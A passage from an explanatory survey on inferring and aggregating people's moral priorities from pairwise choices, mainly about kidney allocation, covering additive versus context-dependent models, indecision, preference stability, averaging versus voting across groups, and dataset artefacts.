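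A weaker position treats weights as defaults. Dancy himself accepts that some considerations start "switched on" and count unless something in the case switches them off. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge go further and argue in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that holism is compatible with principles, since a principle can state the conditions under which a feature counts.

How much a feature's moral effect depends on context matters for any system that learns from examples. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that if no pattern connected the right acts, nobody could learn from a limited number of cases how to judge new ones. Similarly, if a feature could have any effect in the next case, a model could not use 600 answers to predict the 601st. So the useful question is how often people's choices depend on context, and how much an additive model loses by leaving it out.

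### How people say they decide

Keswani and colleagues asked their 20 interviewees to imagine sitting on a hospital committee and to talk through three pairs of patients. The researchers built the first pair separately for each interviewee, using two features that the interviewee had called relevant, with each patient ahead on one of them. The other two pairs were the same for everyone and came from the study by Boerstler and colleagues, in which many participants had changed their answers to these pairs. The interviewees split 14 to 6 on one of the shared pairs and 12 to 8 on the other.

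Of the ten who used thresholds or other nonlinear scales, some counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewer had said that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. One participant, P18, saw little difference between one child losing a parent and two children losing one. These judgments are a problem for a linear model but not for an additive one, which can give two children the same points as one.

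An additive model has more trouble when one feature changes the importance of another. Two interviewees cared about a patient's children only if the children, or the patient, were young. P17 put more weight on waiting time when the patients were similar in every other way, so the importance of waiting time depended on the other patient too.

Four interviewees assigned points to the patients. P15 gave one patient three points, for dependents, years of life and normal weight, and the other two points, for working hours and time on the list. This resembles tallying, which means counting how many features favour each option. It sounds like the simplest possible additive rule, but it can go round in a circle, as with three invented patients:

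| Patient | Dependents | Decades of life gained | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Z | 0 | 3 | 2 |

X beats Y on dependents and life gained, Y beats Z on dependents and waiting, and Z beats X on life gained and waiting. No scoring system can reproduce these choices, because X would need a higher score than Y, Y than Z, and Z than X. Ignoring small differences can also lead to choices that no scoring system can reproduce. P18 dismissed a two-year gap in waiting time as too small to matter. Someone who always did that would treat 0 years like 2, and 2 like 4, but might still care about the difference between 0 and 4.

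Eight interviewees settled a difficult pair with a single important feature. P5 was "in a spot of indecisiveness" and went with years of life.

Fairness often worked differently from the other considerations. Some interviewees thought it unfair to use features outside a patient's control, such as obesity with genetic or social causes, or non-medical features, such as having children. Three suggested using such features only to break ties or giving them little weight. Keswani and colleagues note that fairness may be a constraint for some people and a more flexible consideration for others. Even a very large weight can't represent a constraint, because enough years of life would outweigh any finite penalty for unfairness, while someone who treats fairness as a constraint would refuse that trade for any number of years.

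At the end of the interviews, the interviewees rated five descriptions of how they had decided, including going with their gut and following if-then rules. Many said the best match was giving each feature a weight and adding up the weights, though they could only say which weights were larger. This gives additive models some support, but some interviewees confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. People's explanations of their choices can also be tidier than the process that produced them. Thresholds and exceptions probably came up more often in the interviews than they would with ordinary pairs, because the researchers picked difficult ones.

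### Editing, then comparing

Cousins and colleagues designed a model that could learn rules like these from a person's choices. They started from five axioms, or basic requirements:

1. The order in which the patients appear makes no difference.
2. The chance of choosing A over C follows from the chance of choosing A over B and the chance of choosing B over C.
3. For any patient and any probability, there is some other patient who would produce that probability in a comparison.
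4. If we know how changing one feature affects the choice, and how changing another affects it, we can work out the effect of changing both.
5. The same holds, but only while certain other features, called the context, stay fixed.

The third is a technical idealisation, because a study with 81 possible patients can't produce every probability. The fifth is a looser replacement for the fourth, and the researchers don't claim that either always holds.

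They prove from the first three axioms that each patient has a single score and that the choice between two patients depends only on the difference between their scores. In a logistic model, for instance, a 62% chance of choosing A over B means that A's score is 0.5 higher than B's, and a 73% chance of choosing B over C means that B's score is 1 higher than C's. A's score is then 1.5 higher than C's, which gives an 82% chance of choosing A over C. Adding the fourth axiom makes the model additive, meaning that each score is a sum of points for separate features. If the fifth axiom is used instead of the fourth, the points for a feature can depend on the context. Ordinary logistic regression also assumes that the points for a feature are proportional to its value.

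The resulting model has two stages. In the editing stage, it turns each feature into points, which can mean ignoring crimes or treating one child and two children alike. In the comparing stage, it adds up each patient's points and compares the totals. When fitting the model to real people, the researchers allowed one context feature per person and required the points for every other feature to move in only one direction as its value increased.

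Suppose one child is worth 1.5 points and two are worth 1.6. Gaining two decades of life is worth 0.8 points more than gaining one decade, but only for patients without children. Patient A, with two children and one decade to gain, has 1.6 points. Patient B, with no children and two decades to gain, has 0.8. The difference of 0.8 gives A a 69% chance. If B had one child, B's extra decade would no longer count and B would have 1.5 points, so A's chance would fall to 52%.

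Despite its flexibility, the model can't represent the circle of X, Y and Z, because the second axiom rules it out. This limitation appears to affect its predictions in the researchers' own simulations. They invented five decision-makers who followed rules like those from the interviews, and the model predicted all but the one who tallied better than logistic regression and a small neural network did.

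The table gives average accuracy on held-out choices for the two studies by Boerstler and colleagues, with 15 and 40 participants, and for the five simulated decision-makers.

| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Small neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Additive model with smooth curves | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
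| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

On real people, the new model performs about as well as logistic regression. The gap of 0.01 in Study Two is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.05 for each score, and a version of the model with a different fitting method scored 0.89 there. The gain of 0.04 on simulated people shows that the model can detect thresholds and exceptions when they are strong and it has 1,000 answers to learn from. The real participants gave 330 to 383 usable answers on average.

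These studies don't establish that real people simply weigh moral considerations and add them up. Most features had only three values, so a threshold differs from a straight line only in where it puts the middle value. That left little room for a nonlinear model to do better.

### Three accounts of one participant

Cousins and colleagues compared what they could learn about participant P4 from a logistic model, a two-stage model and a decision tree, which splits cases with a series of yes-or-no questions. The logistic and two-stage models were almost equally accurate.

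| Pattern | Two-stage model (accuracy 0.78) | Logistic regression (0.76) | Decision tree (0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependents and alcohol matter most | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Past crimes hardly matter | Yes | Yes | No |
| Life gained matters only without dependents | Yes | No | Yes |
| A first dependent matters much more than a second | Yes | No | Yes |
| Thresholds for life gained and alcohol, depending on dependents | Yes | No | No |

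The two-stage model and the decision tree work very differently, so their agreement about life gained makes that exception a little more credible. However, both learned from the same answers, and the decision tree predicted noticeably worse.

The accuracies are close partly because few questions distinguish the accounts. The cleanest test is a pair of patients who have the same number of children (at least one) and differ only in life gained. With four features of three values each, about 1.6% of random pairs fit this description, which is around six of an average participant's 383 answers. Asking P4 another 50 such questions would reveal more about the exception than asking several hundred random ones.

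### Priorities about the whole rule

Even the two-stage model scores patients one at a time. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) argue that some priorities concern the decision rule as a whole rather than individual patients. Someone may want the rule to spread benefits evenly, to give each group a fair share, or to treat people alike when they differ only in a trait such as ethnicity. Whether a particular decision serves these aims depends on what the rule does in other cases.

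Their simplest example has two people, Ann and Ben (the names are added here), and two identical goods to give away, one at a time. Someone who cares only about equality wants each person to get one, so Ben should get the first good if Ann will get the second, and Ann should get it if Ben will get the second. These two possibilities cancel out exactly, so the desire for equality alone doesn't determine who should get the first good.

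Now suppose this person gives 90% of the weight to equality and 10% to helping Ann, who is family. Equality has no effect on the answers, so they all favour Ann. A model trained on them learns that only family matters and gives both goods to Ann. By the person's own standards, the best rule scores 0.95 out of 1 and the learned rule scores 0.10. More answers of the same kind wouldn't help. Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels out exactly in every comparison, nobody can recover its weight from such comparisons, even if they know that people may have that priority.

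This proof covers only priorities that cancel out exactly. Other priorities affect the answers, but a standard model can still misrepresent them. Suppose someone dividing two goods wants Ann to get 55% and Ben 45%, and scores each division by minus the squared distance from those shares, summed over both people. Giving both goods to Ben scores −0.605, giving both to Ann scores −0.405, and giving one to each scores −0.005. If the other good is going to Ben, choosing Ann improves the score by 0.6. If it is going to Ann, choosing Ben improves it by 0.4. Averaged over both possibilities, choosing Ann is slightly better for each good. A standard model fits these answers perfectly by always choosing Ann, although the person wanted something close to an even split.

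The examples depend on how people fill in what the question leaves out. Flanigan and Si assume that participants consider every way of handling the other cases and give none special treatment. A real participant might instead assume that current practice continues, or try to balance their own answers over a long session. Either would put some information about fairness into the data, though a standard model would still attribute it to the patients' features.

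Researchers can avoid part of the problem by asking about whole systems, as the heart-transplant study did when it included transplant rates for disadvantaged groups among its outcomes. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe their priorities first, then using comparisons to estimate how much each one counts, but they leave the details to future work. Their method also wouldn't help with priorities that cancel out exactly, which need other kinds of questions.

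### When people cannot decide

Forcing a choice can hide a conflict between priorities. In the interviews on kidney allocation, P14 chose a patient with a dependent over one who would live longer, then said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A dataset would record only the choice, as a 1 or a 0. Flanigan and Si went back to the transcripts and looked for signs of indecision, such as hedging, going back and forth, or calling a choice difficult. They found at least one in 18 of the 20 interviews.

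*Indecision Modeling* (2021), an earlier paper by McElfresh and colleagues, found that participants often said they were undecided between two kidney patients when given that option. It presented several mathematical models of this indecision. For instance, people might be undecided because the two options have similar scores, or because both are very good or both are poor.

Flanigan and Si trace indecision to competing priorities. Their model adds up the evidence for each option separately, while an ordinary model keeps only the difference. Suppose the evidence is 0.45 for saving one's mother and 0.40 for saving a thousand strangers. For a choice between running over an old sandwich and a plastic bag, it is 0.05 and 0. The difference is 0.05 both times, so an ordinary model makes the same prediction for both choices. In the new model, the first choice is a conflict because there is a lot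 of evidence and it is nearly balanced, while the second shows indifference because there is hardly any evidence.

To test the effect of forcing undecided people to answer, the researchers simulated people with known weights on five features. When undecided, the simulated people tossed a coin, followed their most important feature, or picked the candidate most like themselves. The learning algorithm assumed an ordinary logistic model, and the weights it learned were off by 14 to 24% of the largest possible error. The next table shows how much worse the resulting decisions were, as a share of the difference between the best and worst available choices.

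| What undecided people did | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their most important feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

When people fell back on their most important feature to escape hard choices, the algorithm overestimated that feature's weight in 38 of 40 runs. Decisions were hardly worse on average, but anyone reading the weights would have mistaken the fallback for a moral priority.

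Letting people say "undecided" solved this problem in the simulations and also made learning faster, because an undecided answer can narrow the range of possible weights more than a choice can. In the earlier example of two systems, one was better by 0.2 on an outcome with weight w and the other by 0.1 on an outcome with weight 1 − w, so choosing the first showed only that w was above a third. If the person answers "undecided" whenever the difference in evidence is less than a quarter of the total, that answer puts w between 0.23 and 0.45.

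With a moderate amount of indecision, an algorithm that used "can't decide" answers had an average loss of 0.03% after 25 questions, compared with 1.8% for an algorithm that discarded them. Forced choices gave a loss of 1.2%, even from idealised people who were never undecided and whose answers always followed the logistic model. Asking people to distinguish conflict from indifference made almost no further difference, so a single "can't decide" button may be enough.

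These simulated people report their indecision honestly. Real participants might press the button to save effort, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge. Some might also press it because they think two patients have equal claims and a lottery would be fair, which is a firm moral view. The benefit may also be smaller when an algorithm isn't choosing the questions. When indecision was very high, the idealised forced choices did better.

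### Adding up a person's good and bad acts

Language models increasingly judge moral cases too, and can answer far more questions than people can. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's judgement of a person is the sum of its judgements of the person's acts. They asked ten language models which of two people was morally better, first with one act per person and then with two. They used the answers to give each of 229 acts and 160 pairs of acts an Elo rating, a score from chess that rises with each win and falls with each loss.

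The sum of the two acts' ratings explained 73% of the variation in how the models rated the person. Some of the rest must be noise, since each rating came from only about 15 comparisons. But the models tended to depart from the sum in the same cases, with an average correlation of 0.57, which noise alone would not produce.

All ten models departed from simple addition in one way. They preferred a person with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong to a person with two minor virtues, even when the sums were nearly equal. Running into a burning building to save a stranger is an extreme virtue, and returning a lost wallet is a minor one. The average gap was 35 points, which is small. On the usual Elo scale, it means the models would choose the first person about 55% of the time.

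When 25 people judged five comparisons of this kind, they agreed with the models' choice 62% of the time, compared with 91% when one person's acts were clearly better overall. People seem to be more divided than the models about whether heroism makes up for a minor wrong. Replacing people's moral labels with a model's would hide that disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues point out that adding and averaging can't be distinguished when each person has done two acts, because the average of two numbers is always half their sum. The two methods would give different results for people who had done different numbers of acts. For example, returning a wallet adds to a hero's total but lowers the hero's average.

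### Additive models as approximations

The best argument for additive models is that they can predict well without describing how anyone thinks. Someone who followed the fixed rule that Boerstler and colleagues tested (dependents first, then alcohol, crimes and life gained) would not add anything. But if we code each feature's three values as 0, 1 and 2, weights of 27, −9, −3 and 1 produce the same choice for every pair, because each weight, ignoring its sign, is larger than the most the later features can add up to.

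An additive model can also predict choices well when a feature matters in some cases but not others. Suppose someone always favours patients with children and uses life gained only to choose between patients without them. If both patients have children, this person tosses a coin, which no model can predict. A model with 3 points per child and 1 point per decade of life gained gets every other choice right. Its only mistake is to imply that life gained still matters for parents, and we can't detect that by measuring its accuracy. It is more serious if a feature's effect reverses. If this person counted extra years against patients with children, no single weight for life gained would be right both for parents and for everyone else.

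Additive models also need less data, which may be why logistic regression beat the additive model with smooth curves in both kidney studies. A simple additive model is a sensible starting point for someone who wants forecasts from a few hundred answers, with interactions added where a particular exception seems likely. Relying on one for individual decisions is riskier, because in the simulations with forced choices, average losses were below 3% but worst-case losses were as high as 39%.

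Interpreting the weights requires more caution than using the predictions. When a feature matters in some cases but not in others, an additive model gives it a single weight somewhere in between. If a person gives patients without children 1 point per decade of life gained, but gives parents no points for it, the fitted weight will be closer to 0 in a dataset full of parents and closer to 1 in a dataset with few of them. In both datasets, the weight will differ from the one the person applies to any patient.

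## What counts as human moral priorities

People's moral priorities can be defined in at least three ways, and a model's weights can match one without matching the others. Revealed priorities are the order of importance that researchers infer from a person's choices. Stated priorities are the order the person gives when asked. Considered priorities are the order the person would endorse after learning the facts and thinking them over.

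### One respondent, three answers

Maria, an invented respondent, has judged several hundred pairs of kidney patients. She knew how many decades of life each patient would gain, how many children they had and how many drinks a day they had before diagnosis. A logistic model fitted to her choices has weights of 0.4 per decade, 0.5 per child and −0.6 per daily drink. Since some patients had four drinks a day, drinking decided many of her choices.

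Asked what matters to her, Maria says that years of life come first, children second and drinking hardly at all. She would give a patient 5 points per decade of life and 4 per child, and take off 1 point per daily drink. She assumes that drinking caused these patients' kidney failure, but later learns that it didn't. She also thinks about people who wanted children and couldn't have them. She concludes that drinking shouldn't count and that children should only break ties.

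| Pair | Revealed | Stated | Considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gains 2 decades, has 1 child and had 4 drinks a day; B gains 1 decade, has no children and didn't drink | B | A | A |
| A gains 1 decade and has 2 children; B gains 2 decades and has no children; neither drank | A | A | B |

A model trained on Maria's choices would pick B in the first pair, which contradicts what she says, and A in the second, which contradicts what she would say on reflection. Real respondents show similar gaps. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues found that people whose choices depended on only a few features still tended to report more features as important.

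### Which priorities a model should match

Revealed priorities are the easiest to collect in quantity, and they include exact trade-offs. According to Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (2021), people seem to be better at saying which features matter than at saying how much each should count when they conflict. But choices also reflect any false belief, tiredness or dislike affecting the person at the time. We can't tell from Maria's answers whether the weight she gives to drinking is a mistake. Survey choices also have no consequences for the participant, and Boerstler and colleagues caution that doctors or kidney patients might answer differently from volunteers with no stake in the result.

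When people state their priorities, they can rule a feature out, and others can read and dispute what they said. However, people may not know what drove their choices, or may prefer an answer that sounds respectable. A priority such as "years of life come first" is also too vague to determine how many years would outweigh a child. When asked how they had decided, some of the people interviewed about kidney allocation described the policy they would recommend. Their answers are flawed as descriptions of their thinking, but a hospital writing a policy might find the recommendations more useful.

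Considered priorities have the best claim to be the standard, because people already apply this standard to each other. They discount a verdict when they learn that the person who gave it was misinformed, and Maria would discount her own. But nobody can observe considered priorities directly, so researchers have to estimate them, and the result may depend on which facts they provide and how long people have to think. Maria might read another argument and change her mind again. A developer can also overrule people's actual views by claiming to know what they would think on reflection.

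### Correcting for ignorance, confusion and bias

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose a way to estimate considered priorities anyway. They begin with a transplant surgeon who was woken at three in the morning and had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get a kidney. He was groggy, had no time to review their charts and presumably liked some more than others. They would train a model on such a surgeon's judgements in hundreds of calmer cases, then correct it for ignorance, confusion and bias.

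The idea of correcting public opinion has a precedent in law. In the 1970s, US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg cite a 1976 study as confirming this, and want to ask the same kind of question about kidneys.

Their method first builds an uncorrected model in five steps:

1. Ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features should influence who gets a kidney and which should not.
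2. Clarify vague answers, merge duplicates and add features that ethicists have proposed but respondents may have forgotten.
3. Show the edited list to new respondents, and sort the features into relevant, irrelevant and controversial.
4. Ask people to choose between patients when the features conflict, with the option of tossing a coin.
5. Use machine learning to find which features influence each person's choices, and how they combine.

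In preliminary surveys, the vast majority of respondents agreed that race, gender, religion, wealth and reliance on government assistance should not count. Almost everyone accepted urgency, waiting time and the chance of success as relevant. Dependents, mental health and criminal records were controversial.

Researchers would correct for ignorance by giving participants different amounts of information and measuring how their choices change. Suppose people like Maria put an average weight of −0.6 on each daily drink, but only −0.1 once they know that drinking didn't cause the disease. The model could then use −0.1 for people who never received this information. That weight is predicted from a group, though, and any one of these people might have kept their original weight after learning the cause wasn't drinking.

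To test for confusion, researchers would run a different experiment, in which the patients differ in three, six or nine features. If a participant puts a lot of weight on a feature only when there are nine, the complexity may have confused them, and the model would use the simpler cases to predict what they would say if they weren't confused. To reduce bias, researchers would hide features such as race from both the participants and the model. Other features, such as postal codes, could still carry some of the same information, so they would also compare the chances of black and white patients with "other features being equal" and correct for any difference.

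These corrections require moral choices of their own. In the comparison of black and white patients, for example, if the model doesn't use race, two patients who match on every feature it does use must get the same score. The comparison can find indirect bias only if some features, such as postal code, are allowed to differ. Somebody has to decide which differences justify giving one patient a better chance, which is much the same question the model was supposed to help answer.

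Correcting for confusion has a similar problem. When a feature matters only if other features are present, that may be a sign of confusion, or it may be what we should expect if Dancy's holism about reasons is right. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that the two are hard to tell apart. They also accept that editing the list of features requires assumptions and can introduce bias, so they test the edited list on new people.

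Their main reply is that they are helping people apply their own standards. This works well for ignorance, because Maria can confirm that the new fact matters to her, but less well for bias, because a survey majority decides which features are forbidden. A respondent who sincerely thinks that reliance on government assistance should count would have that view removed because of other people's standards. Removing it may be the right policy for a hospital, but the result isn't what the respondent would endorse on reflection.

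Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat the corrected model's output as evidence about what is right, but want the surgeon to make the decision. If the output differed from his own judgment at three in the morning, he would have a reason to stop and think or to consult someone. They describe the experiments as rough suggestions, not all of which they had tested.

### Asking the same person again

All three kinds of priority are easier to model if they stay the same from day to day. Boerstler and colleagues tested this by showing participants the same six pairs of patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They analysed answers from 19 people in their first study and 52 in their second. Participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on easy pairs, and 86 to 90% of the time on the four pairs that divided them most. Only five of the 52 people in the second study never changed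 an answer.

Careless clicking probably doesn't explain most of the changes. The second study asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice. Changes were more common when the person's fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, so many of these pairs were probably close calls.

Keswani and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and 132 of them completed all five. Sessions were about two days apart on average, and each had 60 comparisons of patients described by eight features. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and features shuffled so that people would be less likely to recognise them. In the easiest pairs, nearly every feature favoured the same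 patient. The hardest split the features four against four, as in this one:

| Feature | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years on the waiting list | 9 | 7 |
| Weekly work hours after transplant | 40 | 30 |
| Past serious crimes | 0 | 2 |
| Weight | Normal | Underweight |
| Child dependents | 2 | 4 |
| Years of life gained | 10 | 15 |
| Drinks per day before diagnosis | 1 | 0 |
| Chance of rejecting the kidney | 2% | 1% |

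The 6 to 20% of repeated answers counted as changed were those that differed from a participant's usual answer, a measure that makes people look more consistent than they are. Someone who gives their less common answer 20% of the time will disagree with themselves in about a third of all pairs of answers (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32). Even someone who answered ten times by tossing a coin would differ from their more common answer only about 38% of the time, because the more common answer is whichever side came up more often. An average of 20% is therefore roughly halfway between perfect consistency and tossing a coin.

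The researchers also fitted a separate logistic model to each person's answers from each session and checked how often two sessions' models agreed on 10,000 random pairs. They corrected for chance with

stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, stability is 0.35/0.50, or 0.7. Models that each learn from 60 answers will disagree somewhat even if the rule behind the answers never changes, as Boerstler and colleagues found. Stability also fell as the time between sessions grew, which is better evidence of real change because estimation error should be about the same whether two sessions are two days apart or eight. The correlation between stability and time was only −0.12, so the drift was slight for most people.

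### Telling a change of mind from noise

To look for different kinds of change, Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median on both measures: how steadily they answered the repeated pairs, and how stable their fitted models were. They measured how many features each person relied on with

complexity = −Σ s_k ln s_k

where s_k is feature k's share of the total importance in that person's model. Someone who uses a single feature scores 0, and someone who uses all eight equally scores 2.08.

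| Answers | Model | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few features, and increasingly on the most important |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features, then simplified in the same way |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features, and their importance shifted from session to session |

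Unsurprisingly, one of the two largest groups is stable on both measures and the other is unstable on both. A person who answers erratically gives the fitting procedure erratic data, so the fitted model will vary even if the person's values stay the same.

People who answered less consistently were harder to predict. Neural networks trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 points higher for the least consistent group than for the most consistent. For GPT-2, an older language model trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points, but it made more errors than the personal models in every group.

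In the least stable group, errors grew with the number of questions since training in three of four tests. If the noise in a person's answers were steady, a model trained on Monday would do as badly on Tuesday as on Friday. The growth in errors fits a real shift in how people decided, but it also fits growing boredom, which would add more noise each day.

Keswani and colleagues want a model to follow legitimate changes, such as when someone revises a view after reflection, and to ignore arbitrary ones, such as those caused by fatigue. Their groups narrow the possible explanations, but each pattern still has at least two, which need to be treated differently.

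| Pattern | Possible explanation | What the model should learn from |
|---|---|---|
| Person uses fewer features over time | Tired, and cutting corners | Earlier answers |
| Person uses fewer features over time | Has worked out what matters | Later answers |
| Person keeps using many features | Hasn't formed a view yet | Answers still to come |
| Person keeps using many features | Thinks each case deserves full attention | Current answers, after seeing the inconsistencies |

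Suppose two participants choose Patient A in the first session and Patient B in the fifth. One has decided that dependents matter more than she first thought, and the other wants to finish quickly. Their rows in the dataset are identical, so no fitting procedure can distinguish them. Boerstler and colleagues raise a third possibility, that a person who is indifferent between two similar patients may choose differently on different days while following the same rule.

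Asking people for their reasons might settle which explanation is right, and so might showing them two of their conflicting answers and asking which they stand by. Collecting more choices of the same kind wouldn't. Showing people their conflicting answers would also bring the researcher closer to their considered priorities, although they may then pick an answer merely to seem consistent.

### Learning about one person from a group

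A system that advises one surgeon can be designed around that surgeon's priorities alone, but the decisions of a kidney exchange or a self-driving car affect many people, so its designers have to combine the priorities of people who disagree.

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, estimated individual and group weights together. They used answers from the Moral Machine, where a typical visitor judges just 13 dilemmas. Their hierarchical Bayesian model assumes that each person's weights come from a bell-shaped distribution around the group's weights:

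w_i ~ Normal(w_group, Σ)

The matrix Σ describes how much people in the group differ in the weight they give each feature, and which weights tend to go together. If people who value infants highly also value pregnant women highly, a person's answer about one helps predict their answer about the other.

The model combines a person's own answers with what it knows about the group. For a single weight, the estimate is approximately

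(own estimate / s² + group average / t²) / (1/s² + 1/t²)

where s² is the uncertainty in the person's own estimate and t² is the variance within the group. Suppose eight answers suggest that someone's weight on youth is 2.0, with s² = 0.75, and the group's average is 0.8, with t² = 0.25. The combined estimate is 1.1, much closer to the group than to the person. With ten times as many answers, s² would fall to about 0.075 and the estimate would rise to 1.7.

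Kim and colleagues trained the model on eight answers per person and tested it on the other five, with samples of 4 to 128 people. Its accuracy improved as the sample grew. A version that treated each person separately didn't improve, because it learned nothing about one person from the others.

This is a sensible way to predict the judgements of people who have answered few questions, but it makes people with unusual views look more conventional than they are until they have given enough answers to show otherwise. Kim and colleagues call the group's average weights its "norm", although an average only describes where the group's views are centred. They leave open how to turn individual and group weights into a decision.

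### Voting with models of people

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) proposed a method for making that decision. They had 18.3 million Moral Machine answers from 1.3 million people, about 14 each. Their system learns a model of each person's preferences, combines these models into a single summary, and uses it to simulate an election whenever a car faces a dilemma. They intended the system only for cases where every technical way of avoiding harm had failed and the law didn't settle the matter.

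Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same votes. But Noothigattu and colleagues prove that if the summary model gives each option an average score plus random variation of the same kind, the option with the highest average score wins or ties under all the common voting rules.

The proof makes the system fast, but it means the election decides very little. The imaginary voters are random variations on one summary, so they can't form two camps with opposite values, as real voters might. Most of the moral choice takes place earlier, when the system combines 1.3 million models into one by averaging their weights.

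### An average that describes nobody

Suppose we average the preferences of a committee of five. Three members favour younger patients, two favour older ones, and all five slightly prefer patients who drank less.

| | Weight per decade younger | Weight per daily drink |
|---|---|---|
| Each of three members | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Each of two members | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Average | 0 | −0.2 |

Age matters most to every member of the committee, but its average weight is zero because the members who favour the young and those who favour the old cancel out. Suppose Patient A is 20 years younger than Patient B and had one more drink a day. The three members who favour the young give A a total of 1.8, so each has an 86% probability of choosing A. The other two give A −3.2, for a probability of 4%. The average model gives A −0.2 and picks B, although most members would probably choose A. Its choice depends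 entirely on the extra drink, which wouldn't have decided the matter for any member.

Averaging preserves a committee's unanimous choice between a pair, because an average of negative totals is negative. It can reverse a majority's choice, as it does here, because two members have larger weights than the other three. Larger weights may express stronger convictions, but they may also come from more consistent answers. Averaging raw weights therefore gives less influence to people who answer less consistently. Rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size would remove this effect, along with any real difference in conviction.

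A minority can still have less than its share of influence when everyone's weights are the same size overall. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied a population of two groups, each with a single set of weights. When the groups disagreed about a case, averaging their weights favored the minority less often than its share of the population, and the shortfall grew as the groups' values differed more.

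A case with two features shows why. Each group's weights form an arrow on a graph with one feature on each axis, and in this case both arrows have the same length. The average is an arrow between them. If pairs of patients differ in random directions, the minority wins a share of the disputes equal to the angle between the average and the majority's arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. For a minority of 30% whose arrow is at right angles to the majority's, the average is 23° from the majority's arrow, so the minority wins 23/90, or 26%, of disputes. If the groups' arrows are 150° apart, the average is 19° from the majority's, and the minority wins 13%.

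People might also exaggerate their preferences to pull the average towards them. In the two-group model, this doesn't always lead to a stable pattern of answers, but whenever it does, the majority wins every dispute.

An alternative is to keep the individual models and combine their choices with voting rules that give groups influence in proportion to their size over a series of decisions. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) compared such rules with a single model trained on everyone's Moral Machine answers, and concluded from a small experiment that the single model seemed biased towards majority opinions. However, proportional rules need a series of decisions, because the outcome of a single decision, such as which patient receives a kidney, can't be divided among groups in proportion to their size.

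### Drawing a new set of weights each time

Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, tried another way to keep disagreement in the system. She reused the choices from the study with eight kinds of kidney patient, but estimated a bell-shaped distribution of weights, much like the one in the hierarchical model, instead of one score for each kind. Whenever a patient and donor joined the simulated exchange, the algorithm drew a new set of weights at random and used it to rank the patients who could receive that donor's kidney. As before, the weights only broke ties between sets of swaps.

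Freedman measured how well the exchange satisfied people's preferences by recording each recipient's place in the ranking drawn for that donor, from 1 for the most preferred kind of patient to 8 for the least. Across 50 five-year simulations, the median result was 3.24 with random draws, 3.66 with one fixed set of scores and 4.06 when the algorithm ignored patients' attributes. All three versions matched about the same share of patients overall.

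Some of the improvement was to be expected, because the algorithm with random draws was designed to satisfy the same rankings it was graded on. The effect on patients is more informative. With fixed scores, the exchange matched almost every 30-year-old who rarely drank and had never had cancer. With random draws, it still favoured these patients, but less often, and patients with less popular profiles had a better chance of a match.

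Whether drawing weights at random is fairer than using fixed scores depends on what one thinks of lotteries. Two identical patients may fare differently because the algorithm drew different weights for their potential donors, which looks arbitrary to the patient who loses. But the algorithm sometimes allocates a kidney according to a minority view, while under fixed scores a patient whom most people rank low is at a disadvantage every time. The bell shape is also a limitation here, because if a population consisted of two opposed camps, many of the draws would fall between them and represent a view that hardly anyone holds.

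A method of combining priorities can't determine whose priorities should be included. Freedman's participants came from Mechanical Turk, and she suggests surveying a more representative sample and perhaps giving extra weight to doctors, policy-makers and people in the kidney exchange. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue that the public has some right to have its values represented because it pays for public hospitals, and they note that expert committees often have different values from their community. Adding a thousand kidney patients to a survey sample might well change the average weights, even if no individual's priorities changed.

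## How the dataset shapes the weights

A weight can be a dataset artefact, meaning that it comes from how researchers collected the data rather than from anything people value. Suppose a survey always lists the older patient first, and tired participants click whichever name comes first. A model fitted to their answers will give age a positive weight even if no participant favours older patients. Shuffling the order would remove this artefact. More generally, researchers can test a weight by asking the same people in another reasonable way and checking whether the weight persists.

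A weight can accurately reflect people's preferences even if it is morally objectionable. For example, if people save executives over homeless people because they think executives' lives matter more, and do so however the question is worded, the weight on social status is accurate. Researchers who dismiss every unwelcome weight as an artefact will discard opinions people really hold, but they may also build a survey's quirks into a self-driving car's decisions if they assume that every weight reflects a preference.

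### The Moral Machine

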